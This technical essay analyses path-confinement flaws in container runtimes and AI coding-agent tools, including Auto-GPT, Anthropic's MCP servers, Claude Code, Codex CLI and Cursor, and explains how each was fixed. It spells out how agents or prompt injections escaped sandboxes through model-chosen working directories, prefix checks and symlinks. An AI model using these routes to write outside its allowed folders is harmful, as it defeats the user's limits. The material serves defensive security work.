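The runc flaw let a container's process start outside the container's file system, where it could reach the host's files. While preparing the process, runc accidentally left open a descriptor for a host directory. According to OSV's *runc vulnerable to container breakout through process.cwd trickery and leaked fds* (2024), a malicious image (the package of files from which a container starts) could turn an innocent-looking starting directory into a link to that descriptor. A process already in a container could do the same if an administrator ran another command there with a known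 starting directory.

runc did not check where the process had ended up. Its developers had assumed that a process could no longer enter an outside directory once it had switched to the container's file system. But the open descriptor led to one.

In version 1.1.12, runc began checking that the working directory is inside the container, which stops a process from starting outside it even if runc leaks a descriptor again. It also began closing its internal descriptors before starting the container's program. The developers fixed the known leaks and marked other descriptors to close automatically in case they introduced a new leak later.

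MITRE's *runc container breakout through process.cwd trickery and leaked fds* (2024) classifies the flaw as a descriptor leak and exposure of a resource, not as a race. A descriptor keeps referring to the same file or directory even if its path later points elsewhere, but it also gives access to whoever holds it, so a program that uses descriptors has to control who can reach them.

According to the OSV advisory, three other programs for running containers, crun, youki and LXC, lacked a check on the final working directory, but none appeared exploitable. The advisory attributes this to "pure luck" in youki's case, because the directory it leaked happened to be the container's own. Users who could not update runc could avoid the starting-directory attacks by always starting in the container's top directory, which nobody can replace with a link.

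### Looking up a path beneath an open directory

A program can avoid the gap by opening a trusted directory once and having the kernel resolve each untrusted path below it. The kernel checks each step as it resolves the path and refuses any that leads out of the directory. It returns a descriptor for the file it found, which the program uses from then on.

Unix systems have long had a call, openat, that opens a path relative to a directory descriptor. But according to Go's proposal for a safer interface, openat accepts absolute paths and follows ".." and links out of the directory. The kubelet's developers therefore had to call it for one path component at a time.

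Sarai's advisory disclosing the Docker flaw mentioned work on kernel patches for safe path resolution. Linux 5.6 added the resulting call, openat2, in 2020. According to Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*, it takes a directory descriptor, a path and a structure of options. One option, RESOLVE_BENEATH, makes the call fail if any part of the lookup leaves the directory. The following results assume that the descriptor refers to /home/ana/shop.

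| Path supplied by the model | Result with RESOLVE_BENEATH |
|---|---|
| prices.csv | opens |
| tests/../prices.csv | opens, because the lookup never leaves shop |
| ../taxes/2025.pdf | refused |
| /home/ana/shop/prices.csv | refused, because the path is absolute |
| images/cat.jpg, where images is a link to /home/ana/photos | refused |

The fourth row shows that a harness would need to convert absolute paths before the call, even for files inside the project. If another process moves folders while the kernel resolves a path containing "..", and the kernel cannot confirm that the path stayed inside the project, the call fails and the program can try again. Capsicum's first version avoided this problem by banning "..".

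Debian's copy of the manual describes an alternative, RESOLVE_IN_ROOT, which treats the open directory as the top of the file system. Absolute links then resolve within that directory. This suits container programs because absolute links in a container are normally meant to start from the container's own top directory.

The manual also warns about "magic links", the special paths to open files that played a part in the kubelet and runc flaws. RESOLVE_BENEATH currently blocks them, but this may change, so the manual advises blocking them explicitly.

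RESOLVE_BENEATH does not block every route out of shop. A folder inside shop may be a mount of a folder from elsewhere, and RESOLVE_BENEATH lets a path cross into it unless the program adds another option. A hard link is a second name for the same file and does not redirect the lookup, so nothing in the path shows that the file also has a name outside shop. Because openat2 only opens files, a program that needs to delete or rename one safely has to open the parent folder with openat2 and RESOLVE_BENEATH, then act on the last name in the path within that folder.

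*filepath-securejoin*, Sarai's library for container programs, uses openat2 where the kernel supports it. Its newer functions return an open file instead of a path, so the calling program doesn't need to look up the name again.

WebAssembly, a portable format for compiled programs, applies the same principle through its system interface, WASI. Before executing a program, the runtime opens the directories the user has specified and gives the program a handle for each. The program has to name files relative to one of these preopened directories. The runtime refuses absolute paths, attempts to go above a preopened directory and links that lead out of it.

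Much like Capsicum, preopened directories leave a program with no ambient authority over files, but the protection depends on the runtime's code. If the runtime resolves a path incorrectly, the program may reach a directory it was never given a handle to. As with Capsicum, a project's compilers and test tools would need adapting, here to run as WebAssembly.

The Go programming language added a simpler interface, os.Root, in version 1.24. Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, presents it as a defence against attackers who trick a program into opening a file outside the intended location. A program opens a directory as a root, then opens or creates files through it. The proposal compares this behaviour to that of openat2 with RESOLVE_BENEATH, but os.Root also works on systems other than Linux.

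According to Go's documentation, os.Root follows links whose targets stay below the root, but refuses absolute links. A link between two files in shop would therefore fail if it contained the full path. os.Root does not block mounted folders, other file systems, special files in /proc or device files, which give access to hardware. It also protects only the file operations that a program performs through it. A harness written in Go that used os.Root for its editing tool would still need a sandbox for its shell commands.

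### What developers knew before coding agents

Most of this knowledge was public about twenty years before the first coding agents. In the same year as Garfinkel's paper, Tsyrklevich and Yee's *Dynamic Detection and Prevention of Race Conditions in File Accesses* (2003) proposed tracking file operations on a running system to catch those that interfered with each other. Wheeler's *Secure programmer* (2004), a practical guide for programmers, explained file races and how to avoid them. MIT's operating systems course still covered Garfinkel's paper in 2025 (*6.1810 2025 Lecture 7*).

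Developers could therefore have known that a path can lead to a different file even after it is canonicalized, and that a program should keep using the file it checked. The fixes for the container flaws taught more specific lessons. Docker's 2019 fix showed that a sandboxed party must not choose the directory that limits its sandbox, and runc's early 2024 fix showed that a starting directory needs its own check.

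Convenient tools arrived much later than the warnings. Linux had no single call for a confined lookup until 2020, and Go's standard library had no equivalent until 2025. Even experienced teams made mistakes in the meantime, as the Kubernetes repair shows. A race condition in a coding agent's file tool is therefore easier to excuse than a sandbox that takes its writable root from the model, since avoiding the second mistake requires no special system call.

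## The first file tools for language models, 2023 to 2025

The first agents with file access mostly avoided that second mistake, because the user chose a folder and the model chose only which file in it to read or write. The tools still had to check that the model's path led into the folder, and between 2023 and 2025 several did this badly or not at all.

### Auto-GPT's file names

Auto-GPT, an open-source program from 2023, was one of the first widely used agents. It let a language model pursue a goal over many steps by issuing commands. Version 0.4.1 added a command for running Python code, for which the model supplied the code and a file name. When a user ran Auto-GPT directly on their computer, the program saved the code under that name, then ran it in a temporary Docker container that was meant to have no access to files outside Auto-GPT's workspace.

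Auto-GPT ran the model's code in a container, but it first saved the code to a file from outside the container. According to the project's advisory on GitHub, it did not check the file's name. A name containing ".." could make Auto-GPT overwrite a Python file outside the workspace. If that file was part of Auto-GPT, the model's code would run outside the container the next time the user started the program.

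Version 0.4.3 fixed the flaw. The developers advised anyone who could not update to run Auto-GPT in a virtual machine or another environment where damage to files would not matter. MITRE's *Python code execution sandbox escape in non-docker version in Auto-GPT* (2023), the entry for CVE-2023-37274 in the public list of software flaws, classifies the flaw as code injection. That label describes what an attacker could achieve rather than the cause, which was an unchecked path.

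### Anthropic's Filesystem server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting language models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools for tasks such as reading files or querying a database. An application like Claude Desktop or Cursor acts as the client, passing the model's tool calls to the server and returning the results. The server often runs on the user's own computer with the user's permissions. Anyone can write a server, and a user can add it to an application with a few lines of configuration.

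Anthropic's Filesystem server is one of the official examples. Its README, reproduced in Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, lists tools that read, write, edit, move and search files. The user names one or more allowed directories when starting the server, and nearly every tool takes a path from the model. If Ana allows only /home/ana/shop, the server has to refuse any path that leads elsewhere. She can run it in a Docker container that holds only the folders she has mounted. Without the container, only the server's own code keeps the model out of her other files.

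In *EscapeRoute*, Elad Beber, a researcher at the security company Cymulate, describes two flaws in that code. Beber reported both to Anthropic on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May and released a fix on 1 July.

### Why a text prefix is not a folder

In the first flaw, CVE-2025-53110, the server converted the model's path to an absolute path and checked whether that string began with the path of an allowed directory. If the allowed directory is /home/ana/shop, the check gives these results.

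| Path from the model | Begins with "/home/ana/shop" | Inside shop |
|---|---|---|
| /home/ana/shop/prices.csv | yes | yes |
| /home/ana/taxes/2025.pdf | no | no |
| /home/ana/shop-old/prices.csv | yes | no |
| /home/ana/shopping/list.txt | yes | no |

The test goes wrong because it compares characters, while folders contain whole names. Write the allowed directory as a sequence of names *r*₁, …, *rₘ*, and the path, once canonical, as *p*₁, …, *pₙ*. The path is in below(*R*) exactly when

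*n* ≥ *m* and *pᵢ* = *rᵢ* for every *i* from 1 to *m*.

For shop-old, the third name is "shop-old", not "shop", so the condition fails. A program can compare the names one at a time, or it can add a slash to the allowed directory before comparing the text. No path in shop-old starts with "/home/ana/shop/". With the added slash, the program has to accept the path of shop itself as a special case, because that path has no final slash.

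The error is common enough that GitHub's code scanner has a rule for finding it in Java programs, described in GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability*. Canonicalizing both paths does not prevent the error, because Java's function for doing so returns a folder's path without a final slash. The programmer still has to add the slash.

This flaw exposed only neighboring folders whose names began with the allowed folder's name, but people often name a backup or an old copy after the original. A quick test would probably have missed the problem, since the server correctly refused /home/ana/taxes.

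### A refusal that the server discarded

The second flaw, CVE-2025-53109, was in the server's handling of links. After the prefix test, the server took three more steps.

1. It resolved the path, including any links, and tested whether the real location was in an allowed directory.
2. If the location was outside, it raised an error to refuse the request.
3. An error handler, written for new files that have no real location yet, caught that error as well. It tested the folder containing the original path and, if that folder was allowed, accepted the path.

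Suppose shop contains a link called cover.jpg that leads to /home/ana/photos/cat.jpg. The server finds the real file in photos and raises an error. The handler treats this error as if the file did not exist, so it checks the folder containing the link, which is shop, and accepts the request. When the server opens cover.jpg, the operating system follows the link to the file in photos.

None of the tools in the README creates links, so the link would have to come from another program, another person with access to the folder, or a project that the user had copied. In Beber's demonstration, a local user with few rights created the link, and Claude followed it while running for a user with more rights. Beber also showed that by having Claude write through a link, an attacker could get their own code to run at the next login.

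During the tests, Claude compared the folder it had reached with the server's list of allowed directories and commented that this might be a "security vulnerability". It did so only after gaining access, so a user could not have relied on this warning for protection.

### The repaired check

The disclosures give different version numbers for the fix. In the maintainers' advisory for the prefix flaw, GitHub's *Path validation bypass via colliding path prefix* (2025), one field lists 0.6.3 as a fixed version, while the text gives 0.6.4 as the version to install. OSV's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) both give 0.6.4. Neither number appears in the list of published releases in ecosyste.ms' *@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem*, which goes from 0.6.2 to 2025.1.14. The fixed release that users could install was 2025.7.1, which all the advisories also name. For the link flaw,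 OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025) marks every earlier published release as affected.

*Fix isPathWithinAllowedDirectories for UNC paths on Windows*, a change proposed by Christian-Sidak, shows that the server now adds a separator to the allowed directory before comparing paths. The proposal addresses the opposite error, in which the server refused files that the user had allowed. On Windows, one library function removed a backslash from the address of a network folder, and the next function read the result as a folder on the C: drive. This error is safer than the original flaw, but it gives users a reason to want a looser check.

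In August 2025, stefanpolenz-neurawork reported in *filesystem* that the server looked up relative paths from the directory where it was running, not from the allowed one, so Claude's first call nearly always failed. The user worked out a possible repair with Claude and posted it untested. It looked for the file in each allowed directory, but decided whether the result was inside by comparing text prefixes. Anthropic had released a fix for that comparison about six weeks earlier, and the proposed repair could have brought the flaw back.

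A correct comparison also has to run on every file the tool opens. Eve (2026), in *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server*, reports that a community-written server checked links when the model asked to read a file directly, but checked only the starting folder when the model searched. The server therefore refused to read a linked file outside the boundary but returned the same file's text as a search result. Eve found that Anthropic's server and two other community servers check the real location of every entry they encounter.

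Developers no longer have to write this check from scratch. The official MCP library for Python includes a function that resolves the allowed directory and the requested path, then compares them by whole names. Model Context Protocol's *path_security* warns that this function does not prevent the older link races. It recommends refusing links when opening the file, or using the operating system's confinement, if another program may be changing the folder.

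### The same comparison in Claude Code

Anthropic had also made the prefix mistake in Claude Code. Early versions restricted file access to the user's working directory by comparing paths as text. MITRE's *Claude Code Research Preview has a Path Restriction Bypass* (2025) records the flaw as CVE-2025-54794. Beber reported this flaw too, and version 0.2.111 fixed it by comparing canonical paths.

The MITRE record lists two conditions for an attack. A folder whose name begins with the same characters must exist, or the attacker must be able to create one. The attacker must also be able to get untrusted content into Claude Code's context window (the text available to the model), a condition that would not apply to an ordinary file program.

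Few Claude Code users were still exposed when Anthropic published the flaw in August 2025. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), Claude Code normally updates automatically, and Anthropic had already forced users of versions older than 1.0.24 to update. Users of the Filesystem server, however, had to notice the advisory and install the new release themselves.

### A repository setting that the Git server ignored

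Git is the program most developers use to record a project's history, which it stores in a repository. Anthropic's official Git MCP server lets a model view changes, save them and search the history. A user could start the server with a setting that named one repository, which appeared to restrict the model to that project.

Each tool call also contained a repository path from the model. MITRE's *mcp-server-git has missing path validation when using --repository flag* (2025), the record for CVE-2025-68145, explains that the server never compared this path with the one set by the flag. If Ana restricted the server to the `shop` repository, the model could still name any other repository that the server's process could reach.

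The flaw was that the set of reachable repositories stayed the same whatever Ana wrote in the setting. The invariance test would not have revealed this, because it checked only that the set did not change with what the model wrote. A developer could have found the flaw by changing the setting, repeating a call and getting the same result.

Before running any Git operation, the repaired server resolves the configured repository and the requested path, including links, and checks that the path is inside the repository. MITRE lists 2025.12.17 as the fixed version, but GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), updated three days after the disclosure, corrects this to 2025.12.18.

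The flaw took almost six months to fix. The security company Cyata reported the missing check on 24 June 2025, according to its article *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*. The next day the report was marked "informative", which normally means no immediate action is necessary. Cyata sent a second report on 6 July, showing that related flaws in the same server let an attacker delete files and, with another tool, run code. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July, accepted it on 10 September and fixed the flaws on 17 December.

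### Who chooses the path

Public records list these cases much like flaws in any other software. Each has a weakness class and a score from 0 to 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, which has an older version, 3.1, and a newer one, 4.0. The 3.1 scores for the 2025 flaws come from GitLab's database, including its entry for the link flaw, *CVE-2025-53109* (2025).

| Flaw | Weakness class | CVSS 4.0 | CVSS 3.1 |
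|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT, file name | code injection | – | 7.6 |
| Filesystem server, prefix | path traversal | 7.3 | – |
| Filesystem server, link | link following | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Claude Code, prefix | path traversal | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Git server, repository | path traversal | 6.4 | 8.1 |

The weakness classes are mostly reasonable. Path traversal means getting a program to open something outside the directory it should stay in, and web developers have dealt with it for decades. The repairs are the same as for a website, and none required a change to a model.

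The scores are harder to interpret. The same flaw can be "high" on one version of the CVSS scale and "critical" on the other. CVSS 4.0 also distinguishes harm to the flawed program from harm to other systems, and the scorers applied this distinction inconsistently. They counted the loss of confidential data as harm to other systems for the Filesystem server's prefix flaw, but as harm to the flawed program for Claude Code's.

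Neither version of the scale has a field for who chooses the path, yet this determines whether a missing check is a flaw. If Ana types a path into a text editor, it opens any file she has the right to read, and nobody considers that a vulnerability. But a website that opens any file a visitor names is a confused deputy. An MCP server on Ana's computer resembles the text editor because it takes requests from her own assistant, but a prompt injection lets an outsider choose the path, as the website does.

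A Git tool that opens any repository its user names is working normally, which may explain the first response to Cyata's report, although Cyata does not give Anthropic's reasons. The missing check matters because, as Cyata points out, a project's README or a bug report can influence the arguments, so an attacker needs no account on the computer. The records for the four 2025 flaws list the attack vector as "network", even though the software often runs locally. The Auto-GPT record lists it as "local".

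A model also makes some attacks easier to prepare. An attacker who writes a malicious web page would not normally know that Ana has a folder called shop-old. A model with the Filesystem server can list the allowed directories, look through the folders it can reach, and choose a path that fits what it finds. The need for a similarly named folder is therefore less of an obstacle than if the attacker had to guess.

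A model can also produce such a path without an attacker. In the August 2025 complaint, Claude kept making calls after the server refused the first one, and a model searching for an old price list might similarly try shop-old.

When the Git server reads a file from another repository, the text goes into the model's context, not directly to the attacker, who would need a second tool to send it out. Cyata's attack for running code also needed a tool that could write files, such as the Filesystem server. Cyata therefore recommends reviewing which servers run together, because two tools can do more damage combined than either can alone.

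### Where the allowed directory comes from

In all these cases, the user was supposed to set the limit when starting the program. MCP also had a feature called roots that let the client send a server a list of folders. In its June specification, Model Context Protocol (2025) said that roots "define the boundaries of where servers can operate". The Filesystem server used them this way. Its README recommended roots over directories given at startup, and a list from the client completely replaced those directories, even while the server was running.

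The Model Context Protocol specification now calls roots "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism" and deprecates them as of the version dated 28 July 2026. It tells developers to pass folders through tool parameters, resource addresses or the server's configuration. *Deprecated features*, a guide for the protocol's Python library, suggests using ordinary tool arguments or resource addresses, or having the server embed a request for the list of roots in its reply.

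These replacements are not interchangeable for a server that has used roots as a limit, because the user controls the server's configuration but the model writes the tool arguments. An argument can safely specify the working folder if the server checks it against a limit set elsewhere. But if a developer moves the list of allowed directories into an argument, the model sets its own boundary, as it did in the Codex flaw of September 2025.

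## Codex CLI, September 2025: the command's directory became the writable root

Codex CLI, the terminal version of OpenAI's agent, let the model influence its own sandbox boundary in versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0. When the model asked to run a command, it could name the starting directory, and Codex could then treat that directory as the writable root, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started the session. According to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), this allowed arbitrary file writes and command execution wherever the Codex process had permission.

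Tzanko Matev of Codetracer reported the flaw, according to OpenAI's advisory, *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2025). GitHub reserved the number CVE-2025-59532 for it on 17 September 2025 (OpenCVE, *CVE-2025-59532*, 2025). Version 0.38.0, released the same day, changed only the publishing process (OpenAI, *Releases*, 2025). OpenAI's developers committed a fix on 18 September and had released it in version 0.39.0 by the time they published the advisory on 19 September. Users of Codex's code editor extension needed version 0.4.12 to get the fix.

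In the advisory, OpenAI told users of older versions to update immediately. But in the release notes (copied in NewReleases' *github openai/codex rust-v0.39.0*), it announced a new review command and listed the fix among 14 merged changes, without calling it a security fix.

GitHub rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10 (high) on CVSS 4.0 and classified it as improper input validation. It is easy to confuse with OSV's *CVE-2025-55345* (2025), a flaw disclosed a month earlier in the same sandbox mode. The earlier flaw was that Codex followed symbolic links out of the working directory, so a malicious project could cause damage even if the working directory was correct.

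### One directory with two uses

In its workspace-write mode, Codex lets commands write to the workspace and to temporary folders. At the time, the stored policy did not include the workspace's path. Codex filled in the path each time it launched a command, so the boundary depended on the directory passed to the launching function.

AGCodex, a program derived from Codex, preserves the older macOS code, available as docs.rs' *seatbelt.rs*. The launching function received a command, a policy and a single directory, called `cwd`. In simplified form, it worked like this:

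```
launch(command, policy, cwd):
    roots  = writable_roots(policy, cwd)
    limits = seatbelt_profile(roots, policy.network)
    start(command, directory = cwd, limits)
```

This gives the right result if `cwd` is the folder the user chose. If the model chose it, the function has the faulty design from the shop example. A programmer reading only the function could not tell which case applied, because the code doesn't show where `cwd` came from.

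The Linux version had the same problem. In *landlock.rs* on docs.rs, the function copies `cwd` into a variable called `sandbox_policy_cwd` and passes that variable to the helper program that applies the limits. The developers already had a name for the policy's directory, but they set it to the command's directory.

Codex also had the correct value, the session's directory. An earlier OpenAI change, *feat: make cwd a required field of Config*, had made that directory an explicit setting so that Codex would stop assuming it was the one where its own process was running. But the functions that launched commands accepted only one directory, and the command needed one to start in, so the command's directory also became the writable root.

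Tests of the macOS function could not have revealed the confusion. One test in the AGCodex copy passes in a directory and checks that it is among the writable roots. That result is correct for the session's directory but wrong for one the model chose, and the test cannot distinguish the two because it uses only one directory.

The older function already canonicalized each writable root before adding it to the Seatbelt profile, because some macOS folders have two names. This did not help, since the canonical path of /home/ana/taxes still refers to the same directory. The important change in the fixed version was where the path came from, although OpenAI's advisory also says that it "canonicalizes and validates" the boundary.

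The flaw did not affect the network restriction because the function decided whether to allow network access from the policy alone, without using `cwd`. Codex denies commands network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*, and users control this separately from the writable folders. A command that escaped the project through this flaw therefore could not send Ana's files to a server directly, but a program outside the sandbox could if it later ran a file the command had changed.

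### Two directories and a test

The fix was pull request 3874, a proposed change that the developers then merged. Bolin (2025), in *fix: ensure cwd for conversation and sandbox are separate concerns*, explains that the macOS and Linux functions each took a single directory, although Codex should have set the command's directory and the sandbox's directory independently. The security company Miggo analyzed the patch in Miggo's *CVE-2025-59532* and gives the names of the two new parameters, `command_cwd` and `sandbox_policy_cwd`. The repaired function works roughly like this:

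```
launch(command, policy, command_cwd, sandbox_policy_cwd):
    roots  = writable_roots(policy, sandbox_policy_cwd)
    limits = seatbelt_profile(roots, policy.network)
    start(command, directory = command_cwd, limits)
```

If Ana starts Codex in shop, the model can still run a command in /home/ana/taxes, but the command can now write only to shop and the temporary folders. A command that starts in shop/tests can also write to the rest of shop.

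The fix computes the boundary from the session's directory, so the model can name any directory without changing what the command may write. "Improper input validation" is therefore a slightly misleading label for the flaw, because the fix does not depend on validating the model's directory. OpenAI could have kept the single parameter and refused any directory outside the workspace, but every call would then have needed a correct path check, and prefixes and links create many ways to get that check wrong.

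Bolin also added a test, `sandbox_distinguishes_command_and_policy_cwds`, to check that the two directories were independent. This is close to the invariance test, but it checks only the launching function, not whether the rest of the program passes it the right values. If another part of Codex passed the model's directory for both parameters, the function would work as designed and the flaw would return.

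Using the same directory as both the command's working directory and the writable root is harmless in one part of Codex, a debugging command that lets users try the sandbox on a command of their own. The user types this command, so the model has no part in choosing the directory. OpenAI's developers note in a code comment that the two directories are always the same here, although they keep two variables in case a later option sets them separately.

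### Removing the directory from permission profiles

Over the following months, OpenAI's developers continued to separate the two directories. One problem was that users could list additional writable roots as relative paths in a settings file. In December 2025, *fix: introduce AbsolutePathBuf as part of sandbox config* (Bolin, 2025) changed the type of these values so that they could hold only absolute paths. Codex now has to resolve a relative path in a settings file from the folder that contains the file.

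Keeping two directories also created new ways to mix them up. A correction from 9 March 2026, described by viyatb-oai in *fix(protocol): preserve legacy workspace-write semantics*, concerned commands that started in a subfolder. For example, if the sandbox's directory was shop and a command started in shop/tests, Codex translated the older settings into a newer format using shop/tests but later built the sandbox using shop. If the settings also listed shop/docs as readable, the mismatch could make docs read-only, even though it was inside the writable workspace. This gave the command too little access, so the damage was limited to failed writes.

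By then, OpenAI was replacing the older settings with permission profiles, named sets of rules for files and network access. Converting an older policy into a profile still required a working directory, even when no command was about to run. Bolin (2026) objected in *permissions: make legacy profile conversion cwd-free* that this forced the code to "invent an ambient `cwd`". His change of 24 April, pull request 19414, removed the requirement. A profile could now contain a symbolic entry, `:cwd`, which stood for the current directory without fixing its path. Code that needed actual paths for a particular directory had to call a separate function whose name ended in `for_cwd`.

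The symbolic `:cwd` entry lasted three days. Profiles also had an entry called `:project_roots`, and having both made it unclear which directory was the root for permissions. On 27 April, *permissions: remove cwd special path* (Bolin, 2026; pull request 19841) replaced `:cwd` with `:project_roots`. Codex could still read `:cwd` in saved sessions, but treated it as `:project_roots`.

This change clarified the names more than it changed the behavior. Bolin acknowledged that when Codex turned `:project_roots` into actual paths, it still used the active working directory as the only project root. He left separating project roots from the directory used by tools to a later change. Seven months after the fix, part of the code therefore still treated the working directory as the project, though nothing in Bolin's account indicates that the model had regained control of the boundary.

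The later change arrived in May as pull request 22610. Bolin, whose GitHub account is bolinfest, explains its purpose in a commit message included with bolinfest (2026), in *permissions: resolve profile identity with constraints*. The old workspace-write mode had combined three things:

- rules that should stay the same once a user has selected a profile
- workspace folders, from the session's directory, launch options and older settings
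- folders that Codex needs for its own purposes, such as its memories

The new design stores the workspace folders as a list, separate from the profile's rules. If Ana starts Codex in shop and her profile also names /home/ana/shared, Codex applies the same rules to both folders. It can make them writable while keeping their version-control data and Codex settings read-only. The boundary still depends on a directory, but it is the session's directory, which remains on the list.

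The change also keeps Codex's internal folders out of the list of workspace folders that users see. This makes the list easier to understand, but it doesn't include every folder a command can write to. For example, in workspace-write mode, Codex makes its memories folder writable without asking for approval.

### Separate write identities on Windows

Codex had no Windows sandbox when OpenAI fixed the flaw. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access. The first, experimental version followed at the end of October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Commit Graph*, the log of changes to the Windows code.

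The Windows sandbox relies on access lists. Codex creates a security identifier, or SID, which Windows treats much like the identity of an extra user. It adds this SID to the access lists of folders that commands may write to, and runs each command with restricted rights that include the SID. OpenAI calls it a "capability SID", but it isn't a capability in Hardy's sense, because the command can name any path and Windows compares the command's identity with the folder's access list.

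At first, Codex used one SID for the workspace, the temporary folders and any additional writable roots. Suppose Ana works in a project called shop one day and in another called blog the next. Codex adds the same SID to both folders' access lists, so a command running in blog could also write to shop. The writable set therefore includes folders from earlier sessions as well as Ana's current project. The invariance test would not detect this, because the model has not moved the boundary.

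Pull request 10189, dated 3 February 2026, gave each workspace its own SID. Temporary folders and additional roots still share one that OpenAI describes as applying to the whole installation. The change separates shop from blog, but a folder that Ana adds for one project doesn't get the same isolation.

The identifiers also helped define the sandbox's boundary, and Codex originally stored them in a file inside the workspace, where a sandboxed command could overwrite it. OpenAI's developers recognized that this could weaken the sandbox, and in November 2025 they moved the file to Codex's own folder in the user's home directory.

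When the workspace-folder list reached Windows in May 2026, *windows-sandbox: pass workspace roots to runner* (bolinfest, 2026) also changed the functions that prepare a command. They now require an explicit list of workspace folders, so that new code "cannot silently fall back" to a list containing only the working directory. Codex, which OpenAI also uses to review code, found two calls in a test that still supplied the command's directory. The test would not compile on Windows because those calls passed a single path instead of a list, and Bolin corrected it before merging the change.

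This is stronger protection than the September test because the compiler rejects some mistakes before the program runs. But the compiler can't check where a path came from, so if a programmer put the model's directory into a list, the compiler would accept it.

### Directories that the user adds

Many legitimate tasks involve more than one folder. A developer may need to change a website, the server behind it and a library they share, all in separate repositories. *Codex CLI Multi-Directory Workflows* (2026) describes several ways to permit this, and OpenAI has since added another. The main options are:

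| Option | When the user sets it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `--cd` | at launch | chooses the session's directory |
| `--add-dir` | at launch | adds writable folders to the session |
| `writable_roots` | in a settings file | adds writable folders to sessions that use the file |
| `workspace_roots` | in a permission profile | adds folders that follow the profile's workspace rules |
| `/cd` | during a session | changes the session's directory |

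The last option, `/cd`, is the newest. *Multi-Folder Projects in Codex* (2026), published in July, notes that Codex could not add folders during a session, whereas Claude Code had a command to do this. Changing the working directory meant quitting and starting or resuming a session elsewhere. OpenAI added `/cd` in version 0.149.0 on 20 August, after it had become one of the most popular requests on the project's issue tracker, according to *Working Directory Commands in Codex CLI v0.149.0* (2026).

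Resuming an old session raises a similar problem, because the user may start Codex in a different folder from the one the session used before. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Ask for cwd choice when resuming session from different cwd* made Codex ask which directory to use. Codex also now uses the original directory to resolve any relative paths the user added earlier. If Ana started in shop and added `../shared`, the path still means /home/ana/shared when she resumes from another part of the disk, so a different folder called "shared" does not become writable.

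Permission profiles provide finer control. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a profile can allow writing in a workspace but deny access to particular files within it, and rules for subfolders cannot use ".." to reach a neighboring project. Administrators can supply profiles and limit which ones users may select. If a company's settings and a user's settings add different folders to the same profile, both sets apply. Ana may therefore be able to write to a folder that her company added without her choosing it.

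Profiles are still in beta, and they do not combine with the older sandbox settings. Unless an administrator has restricted the choice of profiles, an older `sandbox_mode` setting in any loaded file makes Codex ignore the selected profile. A user who forgets such a setting may get a different sandbox boundary from the one the profile sets.

All these options let someone move the boundary, as the September flaw did. They are still compatible with the invariance requirement, because adding a folder changes *u*, the user's part of the equation, and not the model's output.

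The two deserve different treatment because Ana already has the authority to write to her own files. When she adds /home/ana/shared, she delegates some of that authority to Codex for a task, whereas the model has none to delegate. A launch option also reaches the harness directly from Ana, without passing through text that a stranger could influence.

This distinction depends on keeping the model away from the user's controls, including the settings files. OpenAI's built-in workspace profile therefore keeps the project's `.codex` folder read-only by default, and OpenAI recommends that users extend this profile instead of writing one from scratch. Likewise, `/cd` is a user's choice only if the model cannot issue the command.

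Users can also set too wide a boundary. Someone who often works across several repositories might add the folder that contains them all, even though it also contains unrelated projects.

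## Cursor, 2026: the same parameter, and a path check that failed open

Researchers at Cato AI Labs, part of the network security company Cato Networks, reported the same mistake in Cursor on 19 February 2026, five months after OpenAI published its Codex advisory. They also reported an independent flaw in how Cursor checked paths, and named the pair DuneSlide. Either flaw let the agent write outside the project and use that access to run commands outside the sandbox with the user's rights.

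Cursor had introduced the sandbox in version 2.0 as an alternative to lists of commands the agent could run without approval. Its developers had found that broad entries on these lists, and even some that looked harmless, gave the agent more permissions than they wanted. They promised that a sandboxed command could write only to the open workspace and a temporary folder.

### An optional argument on the list of writable places

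Cursor's tool for running commands has an optional argument for the working directory. If the model leaves it out, the command starts in the project's top folder. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) reports that if the model filled it in, Cursor added that directory to the sandbox's list of writable places without checking it. This vulnerability is CVE-2026-50548.

```
The model asks to run a command.
Does the call name a working directory?
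    no  -> start in the project folder
           writable: project folder, temporary folder
    yes -> start in the named directory
           writable: the same, plus the named directory   <-- WRONG
```

The correct "yes" branch starts the command in the named directory and leaves the list alone, as Codex has done since its fix.

In the notation of the shop example, Ravia's account suggests that the writable set was

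*W*(*a*) = below(*R*) ∪ below(*c*(*a*)) ∪ *T*.

The set in the Codex flaw lacked below(*R*), so a developer might have noticed failed writes when a command started in a subfolder. Cursor's version had no such symptom. If *c*(*a*) is anywhere in the project, below(*c*(*a*)) is already part of below(*R*), so *W*(*a*) is the set that a sound design would produce. *W*(*a*) differs from that set only when the model names a directory outside the project, a case that ordinary testing might never cover. The invariance test would have exposed the flaw as soon as a developer tried one such directory.

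The public record, MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026), lists 3.0 as the fixed version but does not describe the fix. Cursor is not open source, so outsiders cannot read the change as they can for Codex. Cursor may have separated the two directories, or it may have kept one and started checking it. The second fix would depend on a correct path check for every command.

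### A check that fell back on the name

Cursor's path check had a separate flaw, CVE-2026-50549, which affected the file-writing tool. Cursor relied on its own code there to keep the model inside the workspace. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) describes how the check began correctly, by resolving the path before writing.

```
The model asks to write to a path.
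Resolve the path, including any links.
    resolved, inside the workspace  -> write
    resolved, outside the workspace -> do not write without approval
    could not resolve               -> check the unresolved path;

if it looks inside, write   <-- WRONG
```

Let real(*p*) be the location that a path *p* denotes, if the harness can determine it. A sound check allows a write without approval only if

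real(*p*) is known and real(*p*) ∈ below(*R*).

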